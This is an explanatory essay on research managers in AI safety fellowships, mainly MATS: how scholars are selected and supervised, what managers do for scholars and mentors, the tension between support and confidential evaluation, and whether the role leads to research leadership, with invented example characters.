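# Research managers in AI safety fellowships, and whether the role leads to research leadership

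## How an AI safety fellowship works, and what it means to lead research

AI safety is the study of how to keep advanced AI systems from causing serious harm. It includes technical work on the systems themselves and work on policy, security and forecasting. An AI safety fellowship is a funded placement, usually a few months long, in which someone fairly new to the field does research under an established researcher, called a mentor. The mentor sets or shapes the project and supervises its content. Some fellowships also employ research managers (RMs), who help fellows and mentors with planning, progress, communication and careers, but leave the main supervision of the research to the mentor.

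MATS is one of the more prestigious of these programmes. It works from Berkeley and London, and its initials now stand for Machine Alignment Transparency and Security (in the winter of 2023-24 they stood for ML Alignment & Theory Scholars). It began with a pilot of five people, its co-executive director Ryan Kidd told Jacob Haimes on the podcast *Into AI Safety*. Its home page, *Advance your career in AI alignment & security*, reports 631 participants since late 2021. MATS's *Summer 2026* announced 120 places and 100 mentors for that summer's cohort, the largest so far. MATS is now moving to three cohorts a year, according to MATS (2026). Its first autumn round runs for ten weeks, according to MATS's *Autumn 2026*, and the winter round that starts on 19 January 2027 will run for twelve. MATS now calls its participants fellows, though many of its documents still call them scholars.

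### One scholar's path through MATS

Ruth, an invented applicant, has a physics degree, programs well and has never worked on AI safety. MATS does not require prior experience in the field, so she applies for the winter 2027 cohort. The general form takes her a few hours and requires two long answers, the names of two referees and a 20-minute reasoning test. She also has to choose among seven broad research areas, which MATS calls tracks. She picks the empirical track, which involves experiments on machine-learning models.

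According to MATS, the next stage consists of one or two standard assessments of research taste and technical skill, including a coding test of three to five hours. Research taste is the ability to tell which questions are worth pursuing. Ruth passes and can apply to streams. A stream is one mentor or a small group of mentors, together with their scholars, working on a shared agenda. The mentors read her answers, interview her, may set a work test, and rank the applicants they want. Ruth ranks the streams. A matching process uses both rankings to produce a single offer. MATS's *Frequently asked questions* compares the process to applying to PhD supervisors. Kidd put the acceptance rate at around 7%.

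If she gets in, Ruth works 40 hours a week and receives $19,200 over the twelve weeks, plus housing, travel, weekday meals and an office. MATS tells scholars to expect at least one hour a week with their mentor, and messages in between. The actual amount of help varies a great deal. At the Alignment Research Center, a small non-profit that hosts one of the streams, two or three hours a week is not uncommon. One biosecurity mentor in the autumn 2026 round offers two half-hour meetings and warns scholars not to expect help with debugging code.

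Mentors also differ in how much of the project they leave to the scholar, which matters for anyone hoping to learn to lead. In the stream on defensive cybersecurity benchmarks, scholars are assigned a direction and choose their own tactics. The biosecurity mentor gives scholars wide latitude to pick their own project, subject to agreement. In the stream run by researchers from the AI company Anthropic, mentors pitch projects and scholars spend about a week trying some out. From the second week, the mentor who pitched a project is the main decision-maker on its key milestones. Suppose Ruth's mentor falls in the middle. He describes three problems, she picks one, and they narrow it down together in the first two weeks.

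Halfway through the programme, Ruth submits a research plan. According to *MATS Winter 2023-24 Retrospective*, by Rocket, Vaughan and colleagues, plans that winter had to name the danger from AI behind the work, explain how the research might reduce it, and set out a project to do so. Ten former scholars graded the plans. At the end, Ruth presents her results at a symposium to her cohort and visiting researchers. In 2023-24 this was a ten-minute talk; MATS (2026) described it to summer 2026 applicants as a poster presentation.

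The extension phase comes next and gives scholars a further six or twelve months on the same research. To get in, Ruth needs her mentor's endorsement and a good result from reviewers who assess her two milestones without knowing whose they are. About 80% of applicants get in. During the extension she sees less of her mentor, and MATS expects her to work with high autonomy and holds her accountable for her own progress. MATS estimates that about 60% of all the time scholars spend in the programme falls in this phase, so a typical scholar gets most of her practice at working alone after the three months MATS is known for.

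When MATS decided on extensions in 2023-24, it also considered whether a scholar had won money from an outside funder, which it valued as an external judgement on the research. MATS now arranges the funding itself. This is surely easier for scholars, but it removes a check that did not depend on the programme or its mentors.

### Why mentor time is the scarce resource

Money can buy desks and computing power more easily than supervision, because the few people who can supervise this research have research of their own to do. MATS writes in its theory of change that "our limiting constraint is mentor time", and the survey of mentors that Rocket and colleagues ran in 2023-24 supports this. For 95% of the mentors, time spent on one more scholar would have come out of progress on their own projects. For 74%, mentoring competed with the same projects they pursued outside MATS. The cohort had only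 about twenty mentors, so one person's answer moves these figures by four or five points, but it is hard to doubt that mentoring takes time from mentors' own research.

The sums involved are not small. Scholars in that cohort reported a median of two hours a week of communication with their mentor and a mean of three. At three hours each, 120 scholars would take up 360 hours a week, which is the full working week of nine senior researchers. (The true cost is lower, since a group meeting counts once for every scholar in the room.)

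In 2023-24 MATS was also short of money, and could not pay for as many scholars as its chosen mentors would have taken. Kidd told Haimes that 275 people had applied to mentor for a single summer, that MATS turned most of them down, and that at least a hundred of those it could not take were good enough for him to recommend to other programmes. He still called mentorship "the main bottleneck in AI safety". This is consistent with the number of applicants if the shortage is of time from the particular researchers whom MATS and its advisers rate most highly.

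A programme in this position can be very selective about who works with a mentor. MATS has written that it would rather reject a strong applicant than admit a weak one. The programme can also give other people any of the mentor's tasks that they could do equally well, which is a large part of the case for employing research managers.

The same scarcity affects scholars looking for jobs after the fellowship. In late 2025 John Teichman interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders for MATS. He concluded that AI safety organisations cannot grow as fast as they would like because they have too few senior people to supervise junior ones. Each senior researcher can guide only so many people before the quality drops, so organisations hire people who need almost no guidance and pass over promising beginners. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* (2026), a review of what people in the field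 had written about hiring, reaches a similar conclusion. It estimates that between 2,000 and 2,500 people will complete technical research fellowships in 2026, and reports that experienced researchers who could mentor them are hard to find.

This evidence is thinner than the number of people repeating it suggests. Teichman described his work as a synthesis of impressions from interviews, not a quantitative study. The review relies on Teichman for this point, although it also cites research by BlueDot, which runs AI safety courses. *The most overlooked roles in AI safety*, an article by the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, reports shortages of research managers, executives and founders. It grew out of a conversation with Kidd, though it adds that other leaders in the field say much the same. The review found no systematic data either way on founders and heads of organisations. The shortage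 of supervisors is probably real, since people involved in hiring report it from their own experience, but much of the published case for it traces back to one organisation, whose main work is training researchers.

People also disagree about what kind of senior person the field lacks. Haimes told Kidd that a friend worried fellowships were turning out paralegals when the field needed lawyers, with plenty of people to carry out research and too few to start it. Kidd answered that the heads of research groups he talks to have more ideas than they can pursue and want people to execute them, and that executing well already takes judgement about which hypotheses to test. Teichman's interviews partly support this, since current demand favours researchers who make quick progress on an existing agenda. But most of the technical organisations Teichman spoke to expected people who open up new lines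 of research to become more valuable within two years, as AI systems take over more of the routine experiments. Both views imply that the field needs more people who can direct research, but they differ on whether those people must also supply the ideas.

### Four things "lead" can mean

People use the term "research lead" loosely, for at least four different jobs.

Ruth can become a **project lead**. Four months into her extension, her results stop fitting her original hypothesis. She drops it, settles on a better question, designs the experiments and writes the paper. Her mentor comments on a draft. Nobody works for her, but she chose the question and is responsible if it was a bad one.

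A **team lead** directs other people's research and answers for its results. Karim (also invented) leads four researchers at an AI company and seldom runs an experiment himself. He decides which of their ideas get computing time, reads everything before it goes out, and has to explain to his own boss why the team spent half a year on a project that failed. A real example is Joseph Bloom, a former MATS scholar who heads the model transparency team at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body.

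Hanna **heads an organisation**. She founded a small non-profit and spends her week on funders, hiring and the lease. She may also direct the research, or she could hire Karim to do it. Marius Hobbhahn, another former scholar, is chief executive of Apollo Research, a technical safety organisation in London.

Joel **leads a team of research managers**. After two years as an RM, he oversees three others, divides the streams among them and steps in when a mentor is unhappy with the support. He leads staff but does not direct the research in those streams, and he isn't accountable if a project fails scientifically. This role exists at MATS, which writes in its job advertisement, *Research Manager* (2026), that RMs have grown to lead their own teams of RMs and that a senior RM leads one to four others.

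A fellowship like MATS may well help someone become a project lead but do nothing for the other three. Ruth spends three months, and perhaps another twelve, working on a question that is at least partly her own, and she has to defend her work in writing and in public. She does not review anyone else's work or have to find the money to pay staff. Some scholars do get related experience, though. Kidd mentioned that many have mentored beginners in other programmes, such as the volunteer-friendly AI Safety Camp, during MATS or straight after their extension, and in autumn 2026 MATS opened a track for people who want to found organisations. But for most scholars the programme offers practice in running a project, and the amount depends on the mentor. A scholar who completes an assigned project brilliantly has shown only that she can carry out research. Some of the organisations Teichman interviewed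 similarly complained that three months is often too short to tell a truly independent researcher from one who does well only under close supervision.

People who say that research management produces leaders may mean either of two things, about different people. One is that a research manager's support helps scholars run their own projects, or do anything beyond that, sooner. It is hard to tell whether this is true from where scholars end up, because MATS chooses them partly for how fast they will get there. Kidd told Haimes that MATS picks the applicants it can move fastest into research lead and field-building roles, rather than those it could change the most. Some of them would have led early without any help.

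The other claim is about whether research managers go on to direct research themselves. Joel's promotion is the step that MATS advertises, but it supports the claim only if "lead" means leading staff. To move into a role like Karim's, he would need to persuade an employer that he can judge research as well as support it. Whether managers succeed in doing that is a separate question from whether they get promoted.

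## What a research manager does for a scholar

The work research managers do partly determines whether their scholars, or the managers themselves, learn to lead. Cameron Holmes, who joined MATS in London as a research manager at the start of 2025, describes the job in detail in *About my Job*. He worked mostly with scholars in the extension phase and warns that the main programme in Berkeley may differ.

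### A week with six scholars

Holmes met each of his scholars once a week for about 30 minutes and spent about another hour per scholar on follow-up work.

Suppose Ruth is three weeks into a project on whether a language model behaves better when it can tell that someone is testing it, and she is meeting her research manager, Bridget. Bridget asks how she is and then how the project is going. It's going badly, because last week's effect disappeared when Ruth reworded her prompts. Ruth wants to repeat the experiment on a larger model. Bridget asks what she would do differently depending on the result. Ruth can't think of anything, so they look for an experiment that would show whether the wording caused the effect. Then they cut Ruth's nine questions for her mentor, whom she sees on Thursday, to the two that only he can answer. Before she leaves, Ruth sets her goals for the following week.

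Holmes's list for the weekly meeting includes all of this: progress and wellbeing, the next experiments and objections to them, preparation for the mentor, and goals. The follow-up work is more varied. Bridget comments on a draft of Ruth's research plan, reads her PhD application, finds out why a reimbursement is late and edits the meeting notes for her mentor. Holmes calls this work "lumpy". A scholar may need almost nothing one week, but just before research plans are due, all the scholars have drafts for their research manager to read.

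With six scholars, this comes to three hours of meetings and six hours of follow-up, or nine hours of a 40-hour week. Six is a rough figure from Daniel Filan, a senior RM, in a recruitment post by MATS. MATS (2025) advertised for RMs to coach eight to ten scholars each, which would take 12 to 15 hours a week at Holmes's rate. According to MATS's *Senior Research Manager* (2025), a team of RMs supports roughly 20 to 64 scholars. If four people share them equally, each has between 5 and 16. Sixteen scholars would take 24 hours a week at the same rate, though RMs with caseloads that large probably spend less time on each scholar.

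RMs spend some of their remaining time summarising notes and progress for mentors, and much of it running MATS. Holmes organised talks and lab visits, set up a catering system, looked for office space, drafted policies, and helped with hiring and grant applications. Once he became a senior RM, he also managed other RMs, took on half as many scholars, and spent less than half his time on direct research management. Filan has helped select mentors. Another RM from the London office thinks shaping how MATS grows does more good than coaching scholars (*What I like about MATS and Research Management*). Holmes found internal projects less rewarding than working with scholars, but suspected that some of the projects mattered more.

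### What the support consists of

Holmes lists the services he aimed to offer, but says he didn't provide all of them to every scholar. Some wanted little more than a weekly check-in.

Project management covers plans, weekly goals and sometimes daily updates. If Ruth thinks she has six weeks left for experiments, Bridget might work backwards from the symposium, allow time for writing and practising the talk, and find that Ruth has four. When MATS first tried research management, in autumn 2023, the weekly meeting was mainly about project management. According to Rocket and colleagues, a staff member asked each scholar mentored by Ethan Perez how the project was going, what was holding it up, how much computing power they needed and whether they had feedback for Perez.

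Coaching is about the person doing the project. One scholar in 2023-24 recalled an RM who kept asking what was slowing them down, until they realised they were almost constantly short of sleep. Others got help with decisions they were putting off or conflicts in their group. Jeffrey Heninger, an RM who used to work in plasma physics, writes in the MATS recruitment post that some scholars benefit most from talking about their emotions during an intense programme, while others want help with scheduling or technical details of their topic. His colleague Avery Griffin, a former scholar, says a good RM can find out in half an hour what someone is worried about but hasn't mentioned.

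RMs also give some feedback on the research itself, which Holmes calls "pseudo-mentorship". This includes advice on whether a question is tractable, whether answering it would make AI safer, and which experiments to run. Mentors provide most of this guidance, although Holmes found more room for pseudo-mentorship in the extension phase.

Help with papers is a more ordinary kind of editing. Bridget reads Ruth's draft and can't find the main result until page six, so Ruth moves it to the first page. An RM might also explain career options, comment on job and grant applications, or hold a mock interview. RMs make introductions too. If Bridget knows that a scholar in another stream has already built the dataset Ruth is about to spend two weeks on, introducing them could save Ruth more time than a month of goal-setting. RMs also help with logistics. One scholar in 2023-24 was grateful to an RM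 for setting up their cloud computing.

A sympathetic RM can do all of this and still let a scholar waste three months. Holmes tried to challenge scholars' plans and conclusions, though he admits this didn't come naturally to him. He warns that a lot of support with too little criticism early on can lead a scholar into unproductive work, such as uninformative experiments.

### How managers compare their skills

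RMs at MATS have compared their strengths by each dividing 15 points among four skills. Holmes gave himself six for people management, three for project management, two for life coaching and four for research supervision. He reports that other RMs divided theirs very differently.

The points help decide which RM should help which scholar. If Bridget puts eight points into research supervision and one into life coaching, she is a good match for a scholar with confusing results and a poor one for a scholar close to burnout. The points can't show which of two RMs is better, because everyone has the same total and a beginner's eight may represent less skill than a veteran's four. RMs also rate themselves. Holmes thinks part of being a good RM is knowing your own strengths and quickly spotting where they meet a scholar's needs.

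MATS uses different categories in its current job advertisement, which invites applicants with expertise in theory, engineering, management or communication. Two RMs with the same score for research supervision might therefore help in different ways, one by reviewing code and the other by judging whether a project matters. Holmes mentions that scholars can get this kind of specialised help from RMs other than their own.

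### Mentor, coach, line manager and Community Manager

An RM's work overlaps with several other people's. The table shows how the roles usually differ for someone in Ruth's position. The entries for coaches and line managers describe common practice outside fellowships.

| Role | Who sets the research question? | Does this person evaluate the researcher? | Can the researcher confide in them? |
|---|---|---|---|
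| Mentor | The mentor sets or shapes it | Yes | At some risk to the evaluation |
| Research manager at MATS | The scholar and mentor | No formal say in the extension, but reports concerns | Partly |
| Coach | The client, or the client's boss | No | Normally yes |
| Employer's line manager | Often the head of research | Yes | Within limits |
| MATS Community Manager | The scholar and mentor | MATS tries to keep the role separate from evaluation | Mostly |

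Being evaluated by a mentor makes it awkward to be honest with him. His endorsement counts towards the extension, and outside funders may ask for his opinion too. Rocket and colleagues observed that this can discourage scholars from revealing problems. If Ruth is stuck, her mentor may be the person best able to help her and also the person she most wants to impress. MATS offers every scholar a weekly meeting with an RM by default, so she can raise the problem there without asking for special help.

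What Ruth tells Bridget is not entirely private, however. Holmes removed anything sensitive from the notes he gave to mentors, and MATS planned from the start to share summaries only with scholars' consent. Within MATS, though, RMs may share more. If Ruth says that she no longer gets on with her mentor and is thinking of leaving, Bridget may tell her own manager, Joel, who is a senior RM. In Holmes's office, RMs also discussed difficult situations at a weekly meeting, without naming the people involved. MATS expects senior RMs to tell its directors about scholars and projects at risk, and to report conflicts and concerns about community health promptly to the Community Lead. One scholar in 2023-24 valued their RM most as someone they could talk to safely. That seems fair as far as the mentor is concerned, but Ruth would be wise to ask Bridget what she tells colleagues.

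The Community Manager is the more obvious person to see about a serious personal problem or a conflict, including one with Bridget herself. In 2023-24 the Community Manager offered emotional support and referrals to health services, and 67% of scholars met with them only once. MATS tried to keep community health separate from evaluation where appropriate, so that people would seek help without fear of the consequences. MATS's *Community Manager (Berkeley)* (2026) describes the successor to that job, which still involves confidential information and calls for experience mediating conflicts. The new Community Manager also coordinates with the Community Lead about fellows' needs, and with RMs where necessary, so confidentiality has limits here as well.

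The RM quoted above on shaping MATS prefers the title "research coach". The title suits much of the work, but MATS used to offer something closer to ordinary coaching, called Scholar Support, which it described as a research and productivity coaching service. Scholar Support was optional, and scholars who used it in summer 2023 had an average of 3.4 hours of meetings over the whole programme. Bridget's half-hour meetings with Ruth would add up to six hours in twelve weeks. Scholar Support staff didn't usually speak to mentors, and two scholars in one stream might see different staff. An RM who works with the whole stream can notice that three scholars are waiting for the same decision from their mentor.

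The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) uses the title "research manager" (RM) for a line manager. According to its job advertisement, *Research Manager Alignment*, the RM manages a team of specialists, such as game theorists and machine-learning researchers, and recruits new members. AISI's chief scientist, Geoffrey Irving, leads the research, so even here the RM doesn't set the agenda. But unlike Bridget, who does not employ Ruth, a line manager normally judges how well people do their jobs.

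The limits of the role vary between fellowships. At GovAI, an AI governance organisation, RMs grade applications, interview candidates and recommend whom to admit, according to its job advertisement *Research Manager (UK Fellowships)*. A fellow's RM may therefore have evaluated her before they start working together.

### Hard cases

Some scholars already know how to run a project. An experienced researcher working alone in the 2023-24 cohort told Rocket and colleagues that the ideas for the research plan were valuable, but the meetings were otherwise not a great use of time. Bridget should probably give someone like that a brief check-in and spend the time elsewhere. But it's hard to identify these scholars in advance. Another scholar in the cohort was surprised by how useful it was to have an RM help with goals and changes of plan, and wished they'd had one during their PhD. I expect a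 scholar's experience to be a weaker guide than asking them after two or three meetings.

An absent mentor is a more serious problem. One scholar's mentor that winter knew the project only in outline. The scholar liked the freedom but would have welcomed more involvement. They got enough guidance from another scholar, their RM and conversations with others. Rocket and colleagues argue that RMs are especially useful when a mentor is remote, because they can support the scholar in person and keep the mentor informed. But an RM can't necessarily tell a scholar whether her result is wrong. If Ruth's mentor disappears, Bridget can help most by getting more of his time or finding another researcher to look at the work. If Bridget fills in for him, MATS may not notice that Ruth has no real supervisor.

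This matters most in the extension phase, when all scholars see less of their mentors. MATS had 36 scholars in its spring 2024 extension. About 20 were based in London, where MATS had two full-time staff for research management, or roughly ten scholars per staff member. At Holmes's rate, an RM would spend an hour and a half a week on each scholar, mostly outside meetings, which is useful but not much of a substitute for supervision.

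The opposite problem arises when an RM begins to steer the research. MATS tells applicants that an RM may join a research team "in a supporting role", and Filan became a co-author on one of his scholars' papers. An RM can therefore contribute to the research, but it matters who decides when the RM and the scholar disagree. Bridget is giving feedback if she suggests an extra experiment and Ruth decides against it. But if she gets Ruth to change her research question and the mentor finds out afterwards, she is acting as a supervisor, although nobody appointed her as one. This distinction is less clear at GovAI, where fellows spend two weeks exploring possible projects with input from both their supervisor and their RM, according to GovAI's *Research Manager (Talent Development Team)*.

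RMs might be tempted to steer a scholar's research, because many have done research themselves and, as *Why AI safety researchers should consider a contract* points out, the job doesn't advance their own agenda. But steering could be bad for Ruth even when Bridget is right. When Bridget asked what Ruth would do with the result of her experiment, Ruth had to find a better experiment. Telling her which one to run would have been quicker, but it would have given her less practice at the judgement she needs as a project lead.

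### How much technical knowledge the job needs

People who have done the job disagree about how much technical knowledge it requires. Holmes found that he often didn't need to understand a scholar's work deeply. He could discuss "The Project With Alice" in the abstract and still prompt the scholar to think about priorities, collaboration and uncertainties. When a reader asked what makes a good research manager, he singled out a broad view of the research landscape, including where a given project fits, and an interest in keeping up with it. 80,000 Hours similarly writes that project managers, people managers and executive coaches can make excellent research managers if they have some familiarity with AI safety research.

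In the MATS recruitment post, Filan, Heninger and Griffin say they want research managers to have relevant knowledge and research experience, because someone who is friendly and supportive but has no technical background can't give scholars useful feedback. They add that research managers often have advanced degrees in computer science, physics or similar subjects.

The two sides are closer than they sound. Holmes has a degree in aerospace engineering and spent ten years as a technical product manager in finance, so his case doesn't show that friendliness is enough without a technical background. He also gave research supervision four of his 15 points, more than project management or coaching. All of these people are describing a job they do or did, and their views may reflect their own backgrounds. Filan studied for a PhD in AI, Heninger was a physicist and Griffin had been a MATS scholar,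 so they were likely to consider research experience important.

Mentors provide some evidence for the higher bar. In 2023-24, 40% of those with an RM suggested that the RM could have more research experience. Around 15 mentors answered comparable questions in the same survey, so this is probably about six people. MATS had also asked them which skills RMs could develop, so even satisfied mentors may have made suggestions. In response, Rocket and colleagues made research experience a key factor in hiring for summer 2024. In its current advertisement, MATS accepts technical research as one of several relevant backgrounds, alongside project management, people management and mentoring. It requires familiarity with the basic ideas of AI safety but lists deep knowledge only as desirable.

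I suspect Holmes is right about most of the weekly routine. Bridget doesn't need to understand Ruth's code to see that Ruth has nine questions for a half-hour meeting, or to ask what she would do with a result. But Bridget needs some technical knowledge to recognise a bad answer. If Ruth replies confidently that the larger model will settle the matter, an RM who knows nothing about such experiments will probably believe her. A mentor would normally catch the mistake on Thursday, so the RM's research experience should matter more when the mentor is seldom there. Holmes worked mostly in the extension phase, where that is common, and still found deep knowledge unnecessary in many cases, which somewhat supports his view.

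## What a research manager does for a mentor

On Thursday morning, Ruth's mentor reads half a page of notes from Bridget before he meets Ruth. He learns that last week's effect disappeared when Ruth reworded her prompts, that she has put off trying the larger model, and that she has two questions for him, so he can start with those. A MATS mentor in the summer of 2023 wouldn't have had notes like these, because the staff who coached his scholars didn't usually speak to him.

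### From Scholar Support to research management

MATS kept mentors out of Scholar Support, its earlier coaching service. As Rocket, Gil and colleagues explained in *MATS Summer 2023 Retrospective* (2023), the coaches did not tell anyone who evaluated scholars what the scholars had said, so that scholars could admit to problems. MATS called this an air gap, a computer security term for cutting a machine off from all networks.

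Mentors learned nothing from this arrangement, and the coaches heard much more from some scholars than from others. Of the 60 scholars that summer, 11 never booked a meeting, 14 booked only one, and 10 accounted for half of all the hours. That's reasonable for coaching, since some people need more of it. But even if the coaches had told mentors what they heard, mentors would have learned a lot about some scholars and nothing about others.

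The coaches also lacked information. If Ruth had asked a coach which of two experiments to run first, the coach might not have known that her mentor had lost interest in one of them the week before. In the same retrospective, Rocket and colleagues wrote that strict confidentiality plausibly "leaves too much value on the table". They expected mentors to benefit from knowing how their scholars were doing, and scholars to benefit from support staff who understood the mentor's goals, especially when those goals changed during the programme.

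### The pilot with Ethan Perez

MATS piloted a different arrangement during its autumn 2023 extension phase, with its London programme coordinator and the mentor Ethan Perez running it together. The pilot required weekly check-ins with set questions about progress, obstacles, computing power and feedback for Perez. According to Rocket and colleagues, the research manager condensed the answers into a weekly report for him.

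One person asked every scholar the same questions, so Perez could use the reports to see problems that several scholars shared, which separate coaches would probably have missed. The question about feedback also gave scholars a regular chance to criticise their mentor without doing so to his face.

Perez said the notes were adding "almost all of the value of my 1:1 check-ins" with scholars. If he meant this literally, reading the notes was worth nearly as much to him as talking to the scholars. He learned from them about problems he would have liked to know about earlier, and he only wished the pilot had started sooner. But he was one enthusiastic mentor who had helped run the pilot, and the retrospective includes his opinion of it but not his scholars'.

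MATS made research management its main form of support that winter. Research managers now also meet weekly with most mentors, according to MATS.

### How a mentor gains

Mentors described early warning more vividly than any other benefit. One mentor in the winter 2023-24 cohort said that whenever the RM's weekly meeting with their scholar revealed a small problem or some dissatisfaction, the mentor could deal with it at their own next meeting with the scholar, and that they would otherwise probably have noticed it much later or not at all. The main programme lasted ten weeks that winter, so a misunderstanding that went unnoticed for two weeks would have lasted for a fifth of it.

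Mentors can also make better use of short meetings. A London RM writes in *What I like about MATS and Research Management* that mentor and scholar meet for 30 minutes a week by default, half of what MATS tells applicants to expect. One scholar with a remote mentor in 2023-24 had meetings of 20 to 30 minutes in the final weeks and spent most of that time giving updates. If the mentor has already read a summary, they can use the meeting to decide what to do next.

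Several mentors that winter saw some improvement in their meetings. One said scholars sometimes arrived with a sensible plan for the rest of the programme and knew their deadlines. Another switched to individual meetings after an RM passed on what the scholars thought of the group ones. A third found it easier to judge how a scholar felt about the project's direction, though they suspected they would have settled on the same direction anyway, but more slowly.

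RMs also save mentors time on paperwork. The mentor who valued early warning was short of time and glad that the RM knew how MATS expected reports to look. The RM helped the scholar with the structure, so the mentor could concentrate on the content. RMs can only do this if they know the rules. Another mentor's RM couldn't answer the scholar's questions about applying for the extension, so the mentor had to contact the people in charge of it.

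Some mentors need help managing people. Of the 23 mentors listed for that winter, 16 were new to MATS, and a good researcher may never have had to keep someone else's project on schedule. One mentor said the RM had given the scholars' projects a useful structure that the mentor hadn't quite had the ability or time to provide. MATS now lists helping mentors manage people as something an RM might specialise in, and expects RMs to organise and lead research meetings. Holmes's list of services to mentors in *About my Job* also includes planning milestones for a whole stream and helping scholars prepare demonstrations of their results.

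All of this matters more when the mentor is remote. Ruth's mentor may live in another city and see her only on video calls. Bridget works in the same office as Ruth, so she may notice that Ruth has stopped coming in, or that Ruth and the scholar she shares code with are no longer speaking. The mentor could ask Bridget to look into it, which he couldn't easily do himself.

But when an RM saves the mentor time by writing reports, the scholar can miss out on practice at reporting. A reader of the winter retrospective suggested that RMs gradually stop writing reports for mentors and help scholars write their own, because keeping a supervisor informed is an important research skill. MATS staff agreed that the skill mattered and said it was a main focus of RM training. But scholars had very little time during the ten weeks, and staff thought a workshop near the end, or the extension phase, might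 be a better time to teach it. That seems reasonable for a ten-week project. Still, if Ruth becomes a project lead, she will have to report to funders or a boss without Bridget's help.

### Whether mentors can take more scholars

If research managers save mentors time, it's natural to expect each mentor to take more scholars. The argument has five premises:

1. A mentor's time limits how many scholars he takes.
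2. He spends some of that time on tasks that a research manager could do.
3. When a manager does those tasks, he saves enough time to supervise someone else.
4. He spends the time he saves on another scholar.
5. The programme has a good applicant for the extra place and enough money to pay for it.

In the winter of 2023-24, funding limited how many scholars most mentors could take, although Rocket and colleagues report that some got their maximum number and two went over it. MATS had cut the stipend from $40 to $30 an hour, which allowed it to admit about 18 more scholars. The argument requires mentors' time to be the limit, and Rocket and colleagues recognised that for most mentors it probably wasn't yet. They expected research management to increase the number of scholars per mentor in future cohorts with better funding.

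MATS advertises salaries of $130,000 to $180,000 for RMs in Berkeley, enough to pay for roughly seven to nine of its current twelve-week stipends. The comparison is crude, because a scholar also needs housing and an office, and an RM works with more than one cohort a year. But a programme short of money may have to choose between hiring an RM and admitting more scholars.

It's also unclear how much of an RM's work replaces the mentor's. All the mentors who answered this question said they could have provided some of the same value themselves, but 57% said they probably wouldn't have spent the time, and 43% said they probably or almost certainly would have. These percentages fit a group of 14 mentors, split eight and six. For the eight, the RM was mostly giving scholars help they wouldn't otherwise have had, which is good for the scholars but doesn't save the mentor much time.

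The hours most mentors reported gaining were not enough to take on another scholar. The median gain was four productive hours over the ten weeks. Scholars that winter got a median of two hours of a mentor's time each week, which adds up to 20 hours over the same period. The average gain was about nine hours, so a few mentors may have saved enough time for another scholar.

Even those mentors might have preferred to spend the time on their own research, which 95% of mentors had said would suffer if they took another scholar. For 20%, their other scholars would have lost time too. The 95% figure partly supports the argument, since mentors may agree to take another scholar if each one takes less of their research time. But it also shows that nearly all mentors had something else they wanted to do with a free hour. Rocket and colleagues count more time for a mentor's own research as a benefit.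 Research management could therefore work well for mentors without creating any extra places for scholars.

In the discussion below the winter retrospective, MATS said that funding no longer limited its plans for summer 2024. If the argument is right, we might expect the number of scholars per mentor to have risen after that. It was four in summer 2023, about three the following winter, and 1.2 in the cohort MATS announced for summer 2026. This test is imperfect, because several mentors may share a stream, some may want only one scholar, and the ratio might have fallen further without RMs. But MATS has grown mainly by recruiting more mentors, and these totals give no sign that each mentor now supervises more people.

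RMs may have helped fellowships recruit mentors, because a busy researcher who would refuse to handle deadlines and personal conflicts might agree to one research meeting a week. Rocket and colleagues list research management among the things that make it easier for senior researchers to take on scholars, but they don't estimate how many would have refused without it.

Mentoring itself may also increase a mentor's capacity. One mentor that winter planned to take two or three interns at another organisation the following summer, and thought that without MATS they might have had the confidence to take only one or two. They credited the experience of mentoring, which they estimated had put them three to six months ahead.

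### Reporting to the person who evaluates the scholar

MATS had a good reason for separating evaluation from support, an "air gap" it later gave up. *Air-gapping evaluation and support*, an essay linked from the summer 2023 retrospective, argues that an evaluator looks for flaws to criticise and wants all the available information, while a supporter tries to fix flaws and can do this best if people admit to them. Someone with a drug problem may avoid getting help if their employer might find out. An employer can promise not to punish honesty, but it's hard to make people believe it. The essay therefore recommends that supporters guarantee confidentiality, except where they need to share information to prevent harm to others.

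A research manager can't offer quite the same guarantee. Bridget supports Ruth but also reports to the mentor whose endorsement Ruth needs for the extension. In 2023-24, MATS asked mentors to score their scholars' skills halfway through the programme, so an RM could have passed on bad news from the first few weeks just before the mentor gave those scores. One mentor that winter wanted to keep working with their RM partly because the RM's updates helped them catch things the scholar didn't tell them directly. It's reasonable for a mentor to want that, but the air gap existed to protect scholars by keeping such information from reaching the people who judged them.

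Before sharing notes with a mentor, the research manager gets the scholar's consent and removes anything sensitive. In the Perez pilot, scholars also edited the written reports before Perez received them. Suppose a scholar, Ruth, tells her research manager, Bridget, that she is a week behind, that she has hardly slept since her father fell ill, and that she finds her mentor intimidating. Bridget could suggest telling the mentor only about the delay. Ruth could then read the note and edit it before agreeing to share it.

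This may still hurt Ruth. Her mentor now knows that she is a week behind but not why, and may conclude that she is slow. She might have been better off if he had also known the reason, or had not known about the delay at all. Bridget can point this out and encourage Ruth to mention her father, but Ruth would then have to decide how much of her private life to reveal to someone who is evaluating her.

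Refusing consent is also harder than it looks. If the other scholars in the stream share their notes every week and Ruth doesn't, her mentor will wonder what's wrong. Feedback about the mentor is also hard to keep anonymous. An RM can hide who complained about slow replies, for example, only if the mentor has several scholars. With so few scholars per mentor in summer 2026, many mentors may have had only one.

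Bridget also has to judge what counts as sensitive. Ruth may consider her doubts about the project private, while Bridget sees them as a risk Ruth's mentor should know about. MATS depends on mentors coming back, so an RM has some reason to keep them happy. Holmes thought an RM's core responsibility was to the scholars, which at least gives Bridget a way to decide doubtful cases. One mentor in 2023-24 wished their RM had asked more proactively for the mentor's feedback on scholars. That feedback could help an RM support a scholar, but it would also involve the RM more closely in the mentor's evaluation.

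A reader of the summer retrospective suggested giving mentors anonymous figures on scholars' problems, such as how many are depressed. A mentor who knew that depression was common might be more considerate towards everyone. This would protect individual scholars better than weekly notes, but it wouldn't warn Ruth's mentor that she was in trouble.

It's hard to tell whether scholars became more guarded once staff began reporting to mentors. Scholars were as likely to recommend research management in winter 2023-24 as Scholar Support the summer before; both averaged 7.9 out of 10. This is mildly reassuring, since a serious loss of trust would probably have lowered the score. But the two cohorts were different people, and a scholar could have found an RM very helpful with planning without ever telling them what was really going wrong.

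## How the role differs between fellowships

The same job title can involve quite different work at MATS and at another fellowship. In *Advice for budding research managers*, the MATS employee who prefers the title "research coach" advises people to check what a job involves before they commit to it, and gives the example of Holmes, who is now a research manager at AISI, where the role is significantly different.

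The biggest difference between fellowships is whether scholars arrive with a mentor. At MATS they do, because mentors choose them. Other programmes select scholars first, and then somebody has to work out what each should study and who could supervise it. If the research manager does this, she influences the research before the mentor has seen it.

### ERA's fellowship in 2023

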